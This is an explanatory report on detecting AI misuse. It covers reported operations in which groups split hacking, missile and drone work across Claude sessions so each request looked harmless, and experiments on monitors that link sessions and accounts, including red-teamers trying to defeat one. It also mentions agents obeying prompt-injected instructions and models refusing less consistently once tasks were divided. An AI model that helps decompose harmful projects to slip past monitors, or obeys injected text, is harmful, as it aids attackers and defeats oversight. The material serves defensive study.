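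A user who asks an ambiguous question about a pathogen might learn how it spreads and why laboratories handle it carefully, but not how to experiment with it. If even general information would be unsafe, the model declines, briefly explains why and suggests something safer.

Yuan and colleagues tested safe-completion training on 620 prompts related to biological risk, some of which only looked dangerous. They first compared two models that differed only in their safety training. The safe-completion model was about as safe as the one trained to refuse, and its safe answers scored about half a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. They then compared GPT-5 with o3, an older OpenAI model trained to refuse. GPT-5 was safer and more helpful. A grading model rated the potential harm as moderate or high in 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

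The second, more impressive-looking result may be only partly due to the method, because GPT-5 differed from o3 in many ways besides its safety training. The first comparison is fairer, and for biology it showed a gain in helpfulness with no clear gain in safety. That is still worth having, since students and worried patients get better answers with no apparent loss of safety.

Models graded the answers in these tests, but people reached similar conclusions on a broader set of 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. Three to five reviewers judged each pair of answers without seeing OpenAI's policy. They rated 90% of GPT-5's answers safe, compared with 85% of o3's, and found GPT-5's answer more helpful in 56% of comparisons and o3's in 32%.

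The method would be less helpful to the scientists in Anthropic's cases. A general answer is useful to someone who wants to understand a virus, but someone writing a grant application needs an experimental design and a statistical plan. An honest virologist and a dishonest one need the same detail, so the amount of detail they need can distinguish them from a curious reader but not from each other. The venom project raises another problem. Software that generates new molecules may contain nothing dangerous itself. Any danger lies in what the researcher later generates with it, which may never appear in a request to the model.

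### How much difference the help makes

Whether a provider should accept these drawbacks depends partly on how much an AI model adds to what people can already do. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) provide the best public evidence on beginners in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

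The participants worked without instruction on five tasks that together represent the steps for producing a virus from a known genetic sequence, choosing their own materials and methods. Assessors judged the results without knowing which group each sample came from. Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%), a difference too small to be meaningful.

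Other results suggested a modest benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% kept human cells alive and growing, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Still, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because video shows how to handle a pipette better than text does.

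The models may still have made a difference. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would finish the central tasks. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When they later pooled results from all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of completing the central three by 1.32, with a plausible range from 0.69 to 2.35. Since 6.6% of the internet group completed them, the rate with AI could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 5% to 15%, which includes both a slight hindrance and a serious increase in risk.

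The trial was also easier than a real project in some respects. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did not have to combine the tasks into one continuous procedure. But some participants made little use of the models, and a determined group might learn to use them much better, so Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

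The trial ran with the models' safety classifiers switched off, so it measures the help that the classifiers would have had to prevent, not how well they prevent it. The mid-2025 models probably did not help beginners very much. But those models are now well over a year old, and Anthropic believes that Fable 5 can give substantial help. The trial is also weak evidence about the scientists in the five cases, who already had the practical skills that the beginners lacked. Experts may gain less than beginners from basic instruction and much more from help designing and interpreting experiments.

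### How laboratories review dual-use research

Laboratory oversight starts from a project rather than a question. In the United States, a policy of May 2024 set out which experiments with dangerous pathogens needed special review. In May 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14292 called for a replacement. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, withdrew its rules for applying the 2024 policy that same month, according to its *Implementation Update*. The replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, appeared on 20 July 2026.

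The new policy prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". This means work with a biological agent that could do serious damage to society, if the work is intended to cause one of seven outcomes, causes one or has a substantial risk of doing so. These outcomes include making the agent spread more easily, making it resist treatment and recreating an extinct pathogen. Research that could lead to such an outcome can receive federal money only after a review establishes that it falls outside the prohibition.

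The review starts with the lead scientist, who declares in writing whether the project might fall into either category. An official at the institution certifies the application. If the project might qualify, a panel of at least five experts at the institution works with the scientist to weigh its risks and benefits and plan precautions. A single national body then makes a recommendation to the funding agency, normally within 90 days. If approved work later seems to have become dangerous gain-of-function research, the scientist must stop and report it within 24 hours. A false declaration can lead to a loss of federal life-sciences funding for up to five years. Each year, the national body may audit up to a quarter of the declarations that report no such research.

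These reviewers know who will do the work, where, and with which organism. They can ask questions and require changes to an experiment. But for most projects they don't have to determine the scientist's motives, because the definition depends on what the research might produce. OpenAI's safe completions are similar in this respect. The policy considers who is involved mainly when research takes place abroad. It bars funding for work in "countries of concern" and for foreign work by institutions or individuals on an official list.

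The policy covers American institutions and funding, so it probably wouldn't have applied to Anthropic's five cases, but its categories can still be compared with them. The chikungunya and influenza projects look like research it prohibits. The orthopoxvirus project might have gone to review, since it aimed to weaken a virus but would have produced knowledge about what makes one dangerous. The two toxin projects could have escaped the prohibition, because the policy doesn't prohibit purely computational work unless a listed country, institution or person is involved. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that a group of officials from several agencies will monitor how AI and biology develop together.

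The laboratory policy leaves uncovered roughly the same area as Anthropic's narrower classifier did. This is somewhat reasonable because a design on a computer can't infect anyone, and the policy applies again once a scientist proposes to make the designed agent. But that second check is useful only if someone reviews the laboratory, which an AI provider can't assume when its customer works in another country.

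Fuller information hasn't made it easy to decide where the limit should be. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, reported critics' complaints that an earlier federal panel had reviewed only a handful of experiments and allowed almost all of them. The new policy has also drawn complaints that it is too strict. According to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on scientists' reactions, 40 projects that officials paused in 2025 remain on hold, and about half of them concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, told the outlet the report drew on that the policy could prove either too lax or too strict in practice.

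NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) states that the paused projects must wait until the agency sets its own requirements, which were due in mid-November. A chat user would hardly accept such a delay, but it may be tolerable for an experiment that takes years.

Laboratory review also has to rely heavily on what scientists declare, and a scientist can describe a project misleadingly in a grant application just as in a request to a model. But a review panel has time to check. If it received a description like the later chikungunya write-ups, which emphasized lost functions, it could ask for the underlying data before deciding.

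## Espionage, weapons and procurement: misuse spread over many sessions

An AI provider can't ask a customer for laboratory data, but unlike a review panel, it often has a record of the customer's other requests. Once something raises suspicion, its investigators can compare calls from different sessions and sometimes link several accounts to one group of people. Four operations that Anthropic uncovered in 2025 and 2026 give an idea of how much this helps.

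In September 2025, Anthropic found hackers using Claude to break into companies and government agencies. Its September 2026 report covers the other three operations. A group in northern Yemen wrote guidance software for rockets and missiles, a purchasing manager in Moscow looked for goods for Russian defence customers, and freelance developers in Russia worked on a swarm of armed drones. Anthropic doesn't sort its evidence by unit, so parts of this comparison are inferences from its descriptions.

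| Operation | One call | One session | The accounts | Outside information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign | A routine technical task, such as testing a password | Part of an intrusion, presented as a defensive test | Work on many targets, at several requests a second | Whether the targets had agreed to a test |
| Guided-weapons group, Yemen | Flight software, or a request plain enough to block | One part of a project, with its purpose hidden | Three weapons programmes and a failed test launch | Whether any weapon ever worked |
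| Procurement agent, Russia | A request for a price, or a briefing about getting round trade controls | One order or tender | Five lines of purchasing, some for state customers | Who finally received the goods |
| Drone developers, Russia | Ordinary code, or code with "person" as a type of target | Tests on real hardware | Weapons work in one account, freelance jobs in eight | Whether Russian state bodies paid for the work, as the developers claimed |

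### An attack in small pieces

The hackers chose about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The overall plan stayed in the hackers' software, which divided each attack into small technical tasks and gave them to separate copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), each task "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation".

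The hackers also claimed to work for security firms that were testing defences. A real firm would send much the same requests, and Claude had no way to check whether the network's owner had agreed to a test.

The sustained activity eventually led to the campaign's detection. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. In one example, Claude took one to four hours to find a weakness and prepare and carry out an attack, while a person took two to ten minutes to review its findings and approve the attack. At the peak, the hackers' software sent thousands of requests at several per second, faster than anyone could type. Anthropic worked out the extent of the campaign over ten days, banning accounts as it found them, and confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

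Rapid requests are a good reason to look at an account, but they only prove that a program is sending them. An honest security firm that automates its tests would look similar, and speed will become less useful to investigators as more customers leave agents running for hours.

In a later study with a related limit, Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that the most dangerous users now stand out by how they orchestrate AI rather than by their technical skill. This finding can help investigators decide which offenders to worry about most. But because the study included only banned accounts, it doesn't show that orchestration distinguishes offenders from honest customers, many of whom also run teams of agents.

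An account can even point to the wrong party. In another case from the September 2026 report, criminals stole a company's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. An identity check on the key would have led to the company, which was itself a victim.

### Missiles, drones and eight ordinary accounts

The Yemeni group was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile meant to fly more than 2,000 kilometres, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic glider. Its members used Claude Code in place of human programmers to write the software that steers and stabilises a vehicle in flight. They split the work across sessions and hid what the software was for, so that no single session revealed their full intent, according to Anthropic.

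Some of this software is dual-use, because a hobbyist's drone also has to stay level. But hobbyists don't need a range of 2,000 kilometres, and an investigator who read the sessions together would have had little doubt that the group was developing weapons. The group also test-fired a guided rocket, then returned to Claude within hours to find out what had gone wrong. Even that question could look innocent on its own, because people who build model rockets also have failed launches.

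Anthropic banned the accounts, but the group had already built a simulation toolkit that works without Claude. In Mali, a consultant similarly used Claude to build the state intelligence service a surveillance platform that monitors about 25 million SIM cards. The platform runs on local models, so the ban ended Claude's help with its development but didn't shut it down. Reading many sessions together gives better evidence than reading one, but it takes time, and a provider can't undo the help its model has given by then.

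The drone developers hid their purpose less well. They wanted a drone that could select a target, including a person, and detonate without a human decision. They trained its recognition software on combat footage from Ukraine and repeatedly used one location in the Donetsk region for demonstration strikes. Some individual calls probably made the military purpose obvious.

The accounts were harder to judge. Anthropic linked nine to the group, but eight contained only ordinary freelance work, so a reviewer who judged each account separately would have cleared those eight. Anthropic's stated practice in these cases was to ban every account it could link to the people involved, so in effect it classified the people. This makes sense, because the developers could have moved the drone project to another of their accounts. But it depends on the links being right. If one of the eight had belonged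 to a freelancer who only shared an office internet connection with the developers, the ban would have punished that person for the developers' project. The developers had also got around Anthropic's ban on use from Russia, which gave it a simpler reason to act.

### Reports to the boss

The procurement agent claimed to be a manager at a Moscow design bureau and sought items including German magnetic sensors, several thousand space-grade solar wafers, and oxygen systems for aircrews. In most calls, the agent asked for supplier names, tender documents or emails requesting a quote. Anthropic says this kind of activity is particularly hard to identify because each request seems "individually mundane".

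That is true of a request for a price, but not of everything the agent asked for. Claude also wrote briefings for the agent's director, and these openly described the purchases as a way to evade European trade controls. Anyone who read one would have known what the emails were for. A single call could therefore reveal the operation, though not one of the calls that helped obtain the goods.

OpenAI has found the same habit among people running covert influence campaigns. One user associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, and ChatGPT refused. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026), the user also had ChatGPT edit status reports on a wider set of operations. OpenAI took the evidence as a sign of a "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained" effort to suppress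 dissent.

OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a network that invented American and Chinese immigrant personas to encourage an influencer's criticism of the United States. Many of the network's requests were mundane, such as extracting usernames from text or removing links. But the operators also asked ChatGPT to polish their work reports, and those reports revealed how they tried to keep the operation secure.

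In October, OpenAI reported on a Russian campaign in Latin America that ran a fake research organisation, the Social Research Center. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI didn't see them use it to produce campaign material. The centre's local employees apparently didn't know they were working for Russians (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*), so, like many of the Soviet scientists at Biopreparat, they couldn't have told a chatbot the real purpose of their work.

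Managers of large operations want to know what their staff are doing, so such status reports are likely to turn up again. A classifier may still ignore them if it considers only whether an answer would help someone do harm, because correcting a report's grammar adds almost nothing to the harm. The provider also has to consider what the text reveals about the person who sent it, though this won't help much against someone who works alone and has no manager to report to.

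### What blocking single calls achieved

Screening one call at a time stopped some of the misuse in these operations. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the Yemeni group's requests. Claude also refused nine out of ten direct, openly malicious requests from an Iranian hacker who built malware and phishing pages through free accounts, but it refused less consistently once the hacker divided the work into smaller sessions. Similarly, Claude refused explicit requests for profiling and propaganda from two Iranian surveillance units but built many of their software tools.

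Refusing nine in ten requests gives less protection against a user who can simply try again. But refusals still slow these users down, because dividing a project and disguising its parts takes work. Refusals also leave evidence. The chikungunya investigation, for example, began with a grant application that the biology classifier had blocked.

Ten flags in 100 calls are a reason to read an account but not to ban it unread, because a classifier's errors aren't random. A penetration tester who asks for similar things every day may be wrongly flagged every day. If the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of harmless calls purely at random, an honest user who made 100 calls could expect one false flag and would have about a one in 13 million chance of getting ten or more, so an account with ten flags would be extremely suspicious.

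### Information from other companies and from victims

A provider that reviews all of its own accounts may still see only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) warns that an operator may use different AI models for different steps. In October 2025, OpenAI linked an influence operation on Claude to one it had disrupted a year earlier. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) credits Anthropic's published findings for making the link possible.

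Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on its Mandiant team's investigations of break-ins as well as on use of Google's Gemini models. An investigator brought in by a victim already knows that the victim didn't agree to the attack, which the calls in the espionage campaign couldn't show. By contrast, many of the requests state-backed hackers made to Gemini in late 2025 could have come from anyone. They asked for help with code, background on possible targets and explanations of publicly known vulnerabilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds*.

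In May 2026, Google also reported the first case in which it believed an attacker had used AI to develop an exploit for a previously unknown flaw. The attacker planned to use it on a large scale, but Google thinks its discovery may have prevented that. The group's newer *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, subtitled *From Prompting to Autonomy*, covers misuse of Gemini and of other companies' tools.

### Tumbler Ridge: a question about a person

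On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge killed their mother and 11-year-old brother at home, then five students and an educator at the local secondary school, before dying by suicide. The attack injured about 25 other people, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police.

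In this case, OpenAI had to judge whether a person who talked about gun violence was going to commit it, rather than piece together a divided project as in the four operations. Its automated system detected the account, and staff then reviewed it. Ann O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that staff had not identified the "credible and imminent planning" the company required before contacting the police. Fortune (2026) reported that about a dozen employees debated the decision.

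The attacker also had a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the attacker's name became public. Mother Jones journalist Mark Follman later reviewed large parts of the chat histories from both accounts. He found long fantasies about mass killings, discussions of firearms and explosives, and graphic images of violence, according to *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026). ChatGPT refused some requests and answered others. In November, *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) described a further allegation that ChatGPT had advised the attacker on assembling and using 3D-printed weapon accessories.

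On the day of the attack, the attacker's last exchanges with ChatGPT were about the times of day when school shootings happen. A reporter or a worried parent might ask the same thing. The question is alarming only if a person or system connects it with the earlier conversations. By late September, OpenAI had not told Follman whether its systems ever flagged the second account.

OpenAI banned one account in June, but the dangerous person behind it could open another. Only the police could have found out whether that person had a gun or had frightened people at school, and OpenAI gave them no reason to look.

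OpenAI has since loosened its criteria for contacting the police. A user no longer has to mention the target, the means and the timing of an attack, and mental health experts help assess difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria OpenAI would have reported the June account. The letter also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the thresholds in its automated systems. In April, Sam Altman apologised to the town, and OpenAI published *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which acknowledges that "a single message may seem harmless on its own" and says reviewers also consider the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time.

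In a letter of 26 February, O'Leary dated the work on new criteria to "several months ago", so the criteria may have applied before the attack. If so, reviewing the accounts it had already banned a second time might have led OpenAI to alert the police in time. Global News asked when the changes took effect and got no answer.

Whether looser criteria are a good idea depends on how many harmless people they affect. Seek Your Sounds reported that OpenAI had defended its caution partly by saying that a police visit can be distressing. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 accounts a year contain similar material and that two of their users will go on to attack someone. If OpenAI reports all of them, 998 people face the police needlessly. That is a serious harm, but it seems justified if it prevents even one attack like this one. If OpenAI reported 100,000 such accounts instead, the police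 couldn't follow up on most of them properly, and many troubled people might stop talking about their thoughts at all.

Requiring imminent and credible planning means waiting until an attack is likely. Weighing expected harm against the burden on innocent people supports acting on a much smaller chance when lives are at stake, provided the response is mild, such as a conversation with an officer trained in mental health. This favours the new criteria over the old ones, but the public needs figures on referrals to judge how well the new criteria work.

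The law professor Michael Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, would rather have companies explain their practices than report more users. The Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*, introduced in June, goes partly in that direction. It would set safety requirements for chatbots, including openness about the thresholds for reporting a crisis, according to Digital Watch's *Canada introduces Safe Social Media Act targeting online harms and AI chatbots*.

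After Follman's article, Prime Minister Mark Carney said Parliament would address AI safety in the autumn. It was unclear whether he meant this bill or a new one, according to Karadeglija's *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026). British Columbia's privacy commissioner has ordered OpenAI to hand over documents about the case. OpenAI is contesting the order in court, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

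### How far to trust the companies' reports

The contents of the second account became public through a journalist, not an OpenAI misuse report. Companies choose which cases to publish, and a case that ends with a ban and a lesson learned reflects better on them than one they missed. Anthropic acknowledges that its cases "aren't typical misuse". Company reports are still good evidence that a kind of misuse occurs, since one well-documented case is enough to show this. They are also fairly credible when they record something embarrassing to the company, such as Claude's help with missile software.

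The cases a company reports can't show what share of misuse it catches, because they don't include the operations it missed. This selection may also distort the patterns in the cases. For example, people who run covert operations may tend to write their status reports with a chatbot, or perhaps only some do, and those are the ones companies catch.

The study of 832 accounts covers far more users than a few chosen cases, but it has the same weakness. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that 67.3% of the accounts, or about 560, used AI for offensive tools such as malware. If malware is easier to recognise than research on a target, the true share among attackers is lower.

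Wrongful bans are another gap, because the study would have counted the work of any honest security researchers among the 832 accounts as attackers' behaviour. OpenAI lets users appeal against a ban, but the figures it could usefully add to its *Trust & transparency* page include the number of bans it reversed on appeal. For January to June 2026, the page lists 28 emergency requests from governments and 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child exploitation. A count of reversed bans would give outsiders a first idea of how often OpenAI bans users wrongly, though it would leave out innocent users who never appealed.

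## Experiments in detecting misuse across sessions and accounts

Calls that are very weak evidence of misuse individually can together justify serious suspicion when they come from the same account. Suppose the odds that an account belongs to a misuser start at 1 to 100,000, and that a misuser is twice as likely as an honest user to send a certain kind of call. Each such call doubles the odds. After one call they are 1 to 50,000, which is too low to justify any action. After 17 calls they are about 1.3 to 1, so the account is slightly more likely than not to belong to a misuser. If the 17 calls come from 17 different accounts and nobody connects them, the odds for each account stay at 1 to 50,000.

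This calculation assumes that the calls are independent among honest users and among misusers. An honest user who has sent one such call must be no more likely than other honest users to send another, and the same must hold for misusers. Real calls are rarely independent. A penetration tester who has asked for one exploit will probably ask for sixteen more, because the job requires them. If the first call doubles the odds of misuse but each later one raises them by only 10%, the account's odds end at about 1 to 11,000. Dependence can also make the evidence stronger. If many honest people send one kind of request and many send another, but hardly any send both, the pair is stronger evidence of misuse than two doublings would suggest.

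The calls also have to come from the same person. If a provider mistakes 17 people for one customer, it will calculate odds of 1.3 to 1 that don't apply to any of them.

Companies can't count the operations they miss, but researchers who plant the attacks themselves can measure how well a monitor adds up such evidence.

### Linking requests across accounts

In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026), Brown, Bhargav and colleagues built a monitor that looks for related requests across all of a provider's accounts. ("Stateful" means that the software remembers earlier requests.) Several of them had already described a simpler defence in *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025). That defence reviews one account's past requests and answers and blocks the user if together they amount to misuse, so it works best against an attacker who keeps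 using the same account.

The newer monitor starts with an ordinary safeguard, a language model that rates how suspicious each conversation is from 0 to 1. Another model turns the conversation into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content. The monitor then adds the conversation to the cluster, or group of conversations, whose average embedding is closest, or starts a new cluster if none is close enough. It keeps the most suspicious excerpts from each cluster.

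Most requests get only one check. A request gets a second if it is very suspicious but not quite suspicious enough to refuse, or if its cluster has collected enough moderately suspicious excerpts from different sessions. In the second check, a language model reads the excerpts together and decides whether to allow the request.

To test this, Brown and colleagues hid 50 attacks, based on hacking exercises, among harmless records of coding agents and web chats. They used either 10 or 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one. An attack counted as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests, and a harmless conversation counted as a false positive if the monitor refused anything in it. The baseline was the ordinary safeguard alone, which, at a false-positive rate of 5%, had caught essentially all attacks contained in a single conversation.

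With 10 harmless conversations per harmful one, the linking monitor caught 81% to 87% of the attacks, depending on its settings, and wrongly refused 2.4% to 3.1% of the harmless conversations. The baseline caught 75% and wrongly refused 2.7%. With 100 harmless conversations per harmful one, the linking monitor caught 66% of the attacks and the baseline caught 55%, and each wrongly refused about 1.5% of the harmless conversations. To catch 85% of the attacks at this ratio, the linking monitor had to refuse 4.3% of the harmless conversations and the baseline had to refuse 9%.

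Linking accounts helped moderately, but detection became harder for the monitor as harmless traffic grew. Real misuse is probably far rarer than one conversation in a hundred, so most flags would be false even at the 1.5% setting.

The linking monitor also caught attacks sooner. Among the attacks that took longest to detect, it needed about 25 harmful steps, compared with 37 for the baseline. Part of this gain comes from missing fewer attacks, since a missed attack counted at its full length. An attacker who gets through 25 steps before the first refusal has still received a lot of help.

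Six people who knew exactly how the monitor worked then spent two months trying to defeat successive versions of it. They made more than 100,000 attempts under 1,159 user names. The monitor also caught many ordinary jailbreaks, because people tend to reuse variants of the same one under different names. It flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions. Within one conversation, the flagging rate rose at first, then levelled off. This is roughly what one would expect from the problem with independence, since more of the same from one conversation adds little new evidence.

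The exercise also showed that some false alarms occurred because ambiguous excerpts stayed in a cluster's memory for too long and made later harmless requests look worse. In response, Brown and colleagues removed duplicates and showed the second check only the most suspicious excerpts. They don't regard the problem as solved and say a determined attacker can still hide evidence and complete part of a task.

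### Tracking what a user has been enabled to do

A monitor that rates suspicion depends partly on how a request sounds, and users can give an innocent reason for almost anything. Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, propose ignoring the reason, recording what the model has produced for each user, and adding it up over many sessions. OpenAI's safe-completion training also focuses on the content of answers, but it considers them one at a time.

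Experts first list capabilities and specify which ones each kind of attack requires. For phishing, these might include a form that collects passwords, an email template and instructions for hosting a web page. A language model then reads the assistant's side of each session and marks each capability with a 1 if the session produced it and a 0 if it didn't. A capability gets a 1 in the user's total if any session produced it. For example, four sessions marked (1,0,0), (0,0,0), (1,0,0) and (0,1,0) give a total of (1,1,0), so the user has two of the three capabilities. The provider decides what fraction of the required capabilities should trigger a flag.

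This method handles the penetration tester's sixteen similar requests well, because repeated requests for the same thing don't add to the count. A new component counts in full, even after months of harmless conversations. A human reviewer also gets a statement they can check, such as "two of three components", instead of only a score.

Isak and Dressman tested three detectors on 336 scenarios. The harmless material came from failed attack attempts and from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. All three detectors used the same language model:

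- The per-session detector judged every session separately. It caught only 44.6% of the attacks, but 96.2% of its flags were right.
- The compression detector picked the 20 most suspicious messages from a user's whole history and judged them together. It caught 72.0%, and 94.5% of its flags were right.
- Magnet caught 75.0%. Its F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flags that are right, was 84.0%, against 81.8% for the compression detector and 61.0% for the per-session detector. This implies that about 95% of Magnet's flags were right.

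Nearly all the improvement came from looking across sessions, which the compression detector also did. If half the scenarios were attacks, Magnet's lead of three percentage points amounts to about five attacks, too few to show that tracking capabilities works better in general. Stronger evidence for Magnet comes from a test in which a user's history contained many copies of one session's messages. The copies crowded out other evidence, so the share of attacks that the compression detector caught fell from 59% to 43%, while Magnet still caught 66%.

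If we again assume that half the scenarios were attacks, Magnet wrongly flagged 3% to 4% of the harmless ones. If only one user in 1,000 misused the model, about one flag in 50 would be correct.

The study covered only phishing and making an incendiary device. Magnet can detect only attacks that an expert has already put on the list, and Isak and Dressman assumed that each attacker used a single user ID. They suggest that payment details or device information might link accounts more reliably, but they didn't test this.

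### When does a conversation become harmful?

In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested both whether and when monitors raise a flag, because a flag is of limited use after an agent has already sent stolen data to someone. They assembled about 6,200 transcripts of agents at work and ran 17 monitor configurations on them. In some harmful transcripts, the user leads the agent towards a harmful goal over many requests. In others, the user is innocent, but the agent obeys instructions hidden in an email or other document it reads (prompt injection).

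Pramod and colleagues define a "harm window" for each harmful transcript. It opens when the agent first commits to a harmful action and closes when the agent carries out the final goal. In one 72-message transcript, the window runs from message 25 to message 68. A monitor gets credit only if its first flag falls inside the window, because before it opens there is nothing harmful to stop, and after it closes it is too late.

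They also report the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen harmful transcript a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A monitor that guesses has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1. The table gives results for four configurations built on the model Gemma 4. The two middle columns use settings that flagged at most 10% of harmless transcripts.

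| What the monitor reads and rates | AUC, harmful user | Harmful transcripts flagged | First flag in the harm window | AUC, prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message only | 0.904 | 78.4% | 33.4% | 0.921 |
| The whole conversation, for the intent behind the tasks | 0.960 | 95.6% | 16.6% | 0.521 |
| The whole conversation, for the agent's latest action | 0.952 | 94.3% | 43.3% | 0.985 |
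| Quotations that another step picks from the conversation | 0.953 | 93.2% | 49.5% | 0.990 |

Reading the whole conversation clearly helped the monitors recognise a harmful user, but even the best configuration raised its first flag in the harm window in only about half of the transcripts. The figures in that column are somewhat inflated because Pramod and colleagues chose the best settings after seeing the results. When they fixed the settings beforehand, the figures fell by about 12 percentage points on average.

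Most of the badly timed flags came too early. Pramod and colleagues examined 21 of them and found that 18 concerned preparation, such as drafting a deceptive message that the agent had not yet sent. Two concerned steps that were already harmful, and one had no good reason. An investigator may welcome an early flag on preparation, but it is a poor reason to stop the agent, because some people who draft such a message will never send it.

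The monitor that rated the intent behind the tasks did little better than guessing on prompt injection, where the user has no harmful intent to detect. Rating the agent's actions worked for both threats. This supports Isak and Dressman's view that a model's actions are more reliable evidence than the user's apparent intent, although the two studies test it in different ways.

Pramod and colleagues also made versions of the transcripts in which the agent refuses at the first harmful step. On most of the models they tried, monitors that rated actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these. Monitors that rated intent flagged over 80% on nearly every model, often because the refusal mentioned a harmful purpose. They count these flags as false positives, since the agent was about to decline anyway. That is reasonable if a flag stops the conversation, but a refused request can be useful to a provider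 deciding which accounts to read, as it was in the chikungunya case.

The benchmark covers only single transcripts, so it doesn't measure how well a monitor would time its flags across sessions. That would probably be harder, because a provider would have to decide which of many separate conversations marked the start of the harm.

### Storage and computing

Unlike a monitor that judges one call at a time, which needs no memory, Brown and colleagues' monitor has to store cluster averages and suspicious excerpts from many customers, and this store grows in proportion to the number of clusters. Keeping the averages lets the monitor compare a new request with a limited number of them instead of with every earlier conversation. About 99% of requests had almost no extra delay, and the second check slowed only the rest.

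Magnet could keep much less, perhaps only a row of ones and zeros for each user, but a language model has to read every session to fill in the row. A reviewer checking a flag would also need the original text, which the provider may not have kept.

Rereading a conversation at every step also takes a lot of compute. If a conversation has 100 messages of equal length, a monitor that reads each message once reads 100 messages, while one that starts from the beginning each time reads 5,050. Letting the monitor reason at length before giving a score adds more. In Pramod and colleagues' tests on Qwen3.6, this made the monitor's output 38 to 113 times as long and slightly lowered the AUC. On Gemma 4, it brought a small improvement with a similar increase in output. A probe that needs little compute, such as the one Alfano and colleagues built, might supply the first suspicion score, so that only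 a few cases need rereading or long reasoning.

### Honest people who do similar work

Clustering groups similar requests, and honest people in the same profession send similar requests. Brown and colleagues' second check gives more weight to a pattern that appears in several sessions than to repetition in one. This makes sense if one attacker is behind the sessions, but fifty security testers examining the same popular program will also produce a pattern across fifty sessions, and none of them can explain what the others are doing.

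The study's false-positive rates are weak evidence about this, because its harmless traffic consisted mostly of ordinary programming and web tasks. Its policy also prohibited hacking exercises, so some work that honest students do was counted as an attack. Brown and colleagues chose that policy to have something realistic to detect and don't claim that providers should adopt it.

Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026) tested a version of the clustering monitor on prompts from real users in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*. With no attack under way, it blocked 3.5% of the harmless prompts, ten times the 0.35% blocked by a classifier that judged each prompt separately. Once this version classifies a cluster as harmful, it keeps the cluster blocked, so it also refuses anyone who later asks something similar. A less drastic rule might do better, and Sabolić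 and colleagues did not try to lower the rate. They also caution that their prompts came from public collections, which may differ from a provider's own traffic.

Magnet makes a different kind of mistake. It can combine unrelated jobs that one person has done, though it doesn't mix up different people unless they share an account. A web developer might ask for a login form in March, a password-reset email in June and hosting instructions in September. Those are the three phishing components, and because the total never goes down, a long-standing customer is more likely to reach the threshold than a new one. The WildChat conversations come from the general public and probably include few such developers. A provider could reduce the problem by letting old components expire, but that would also help a patient attacker.

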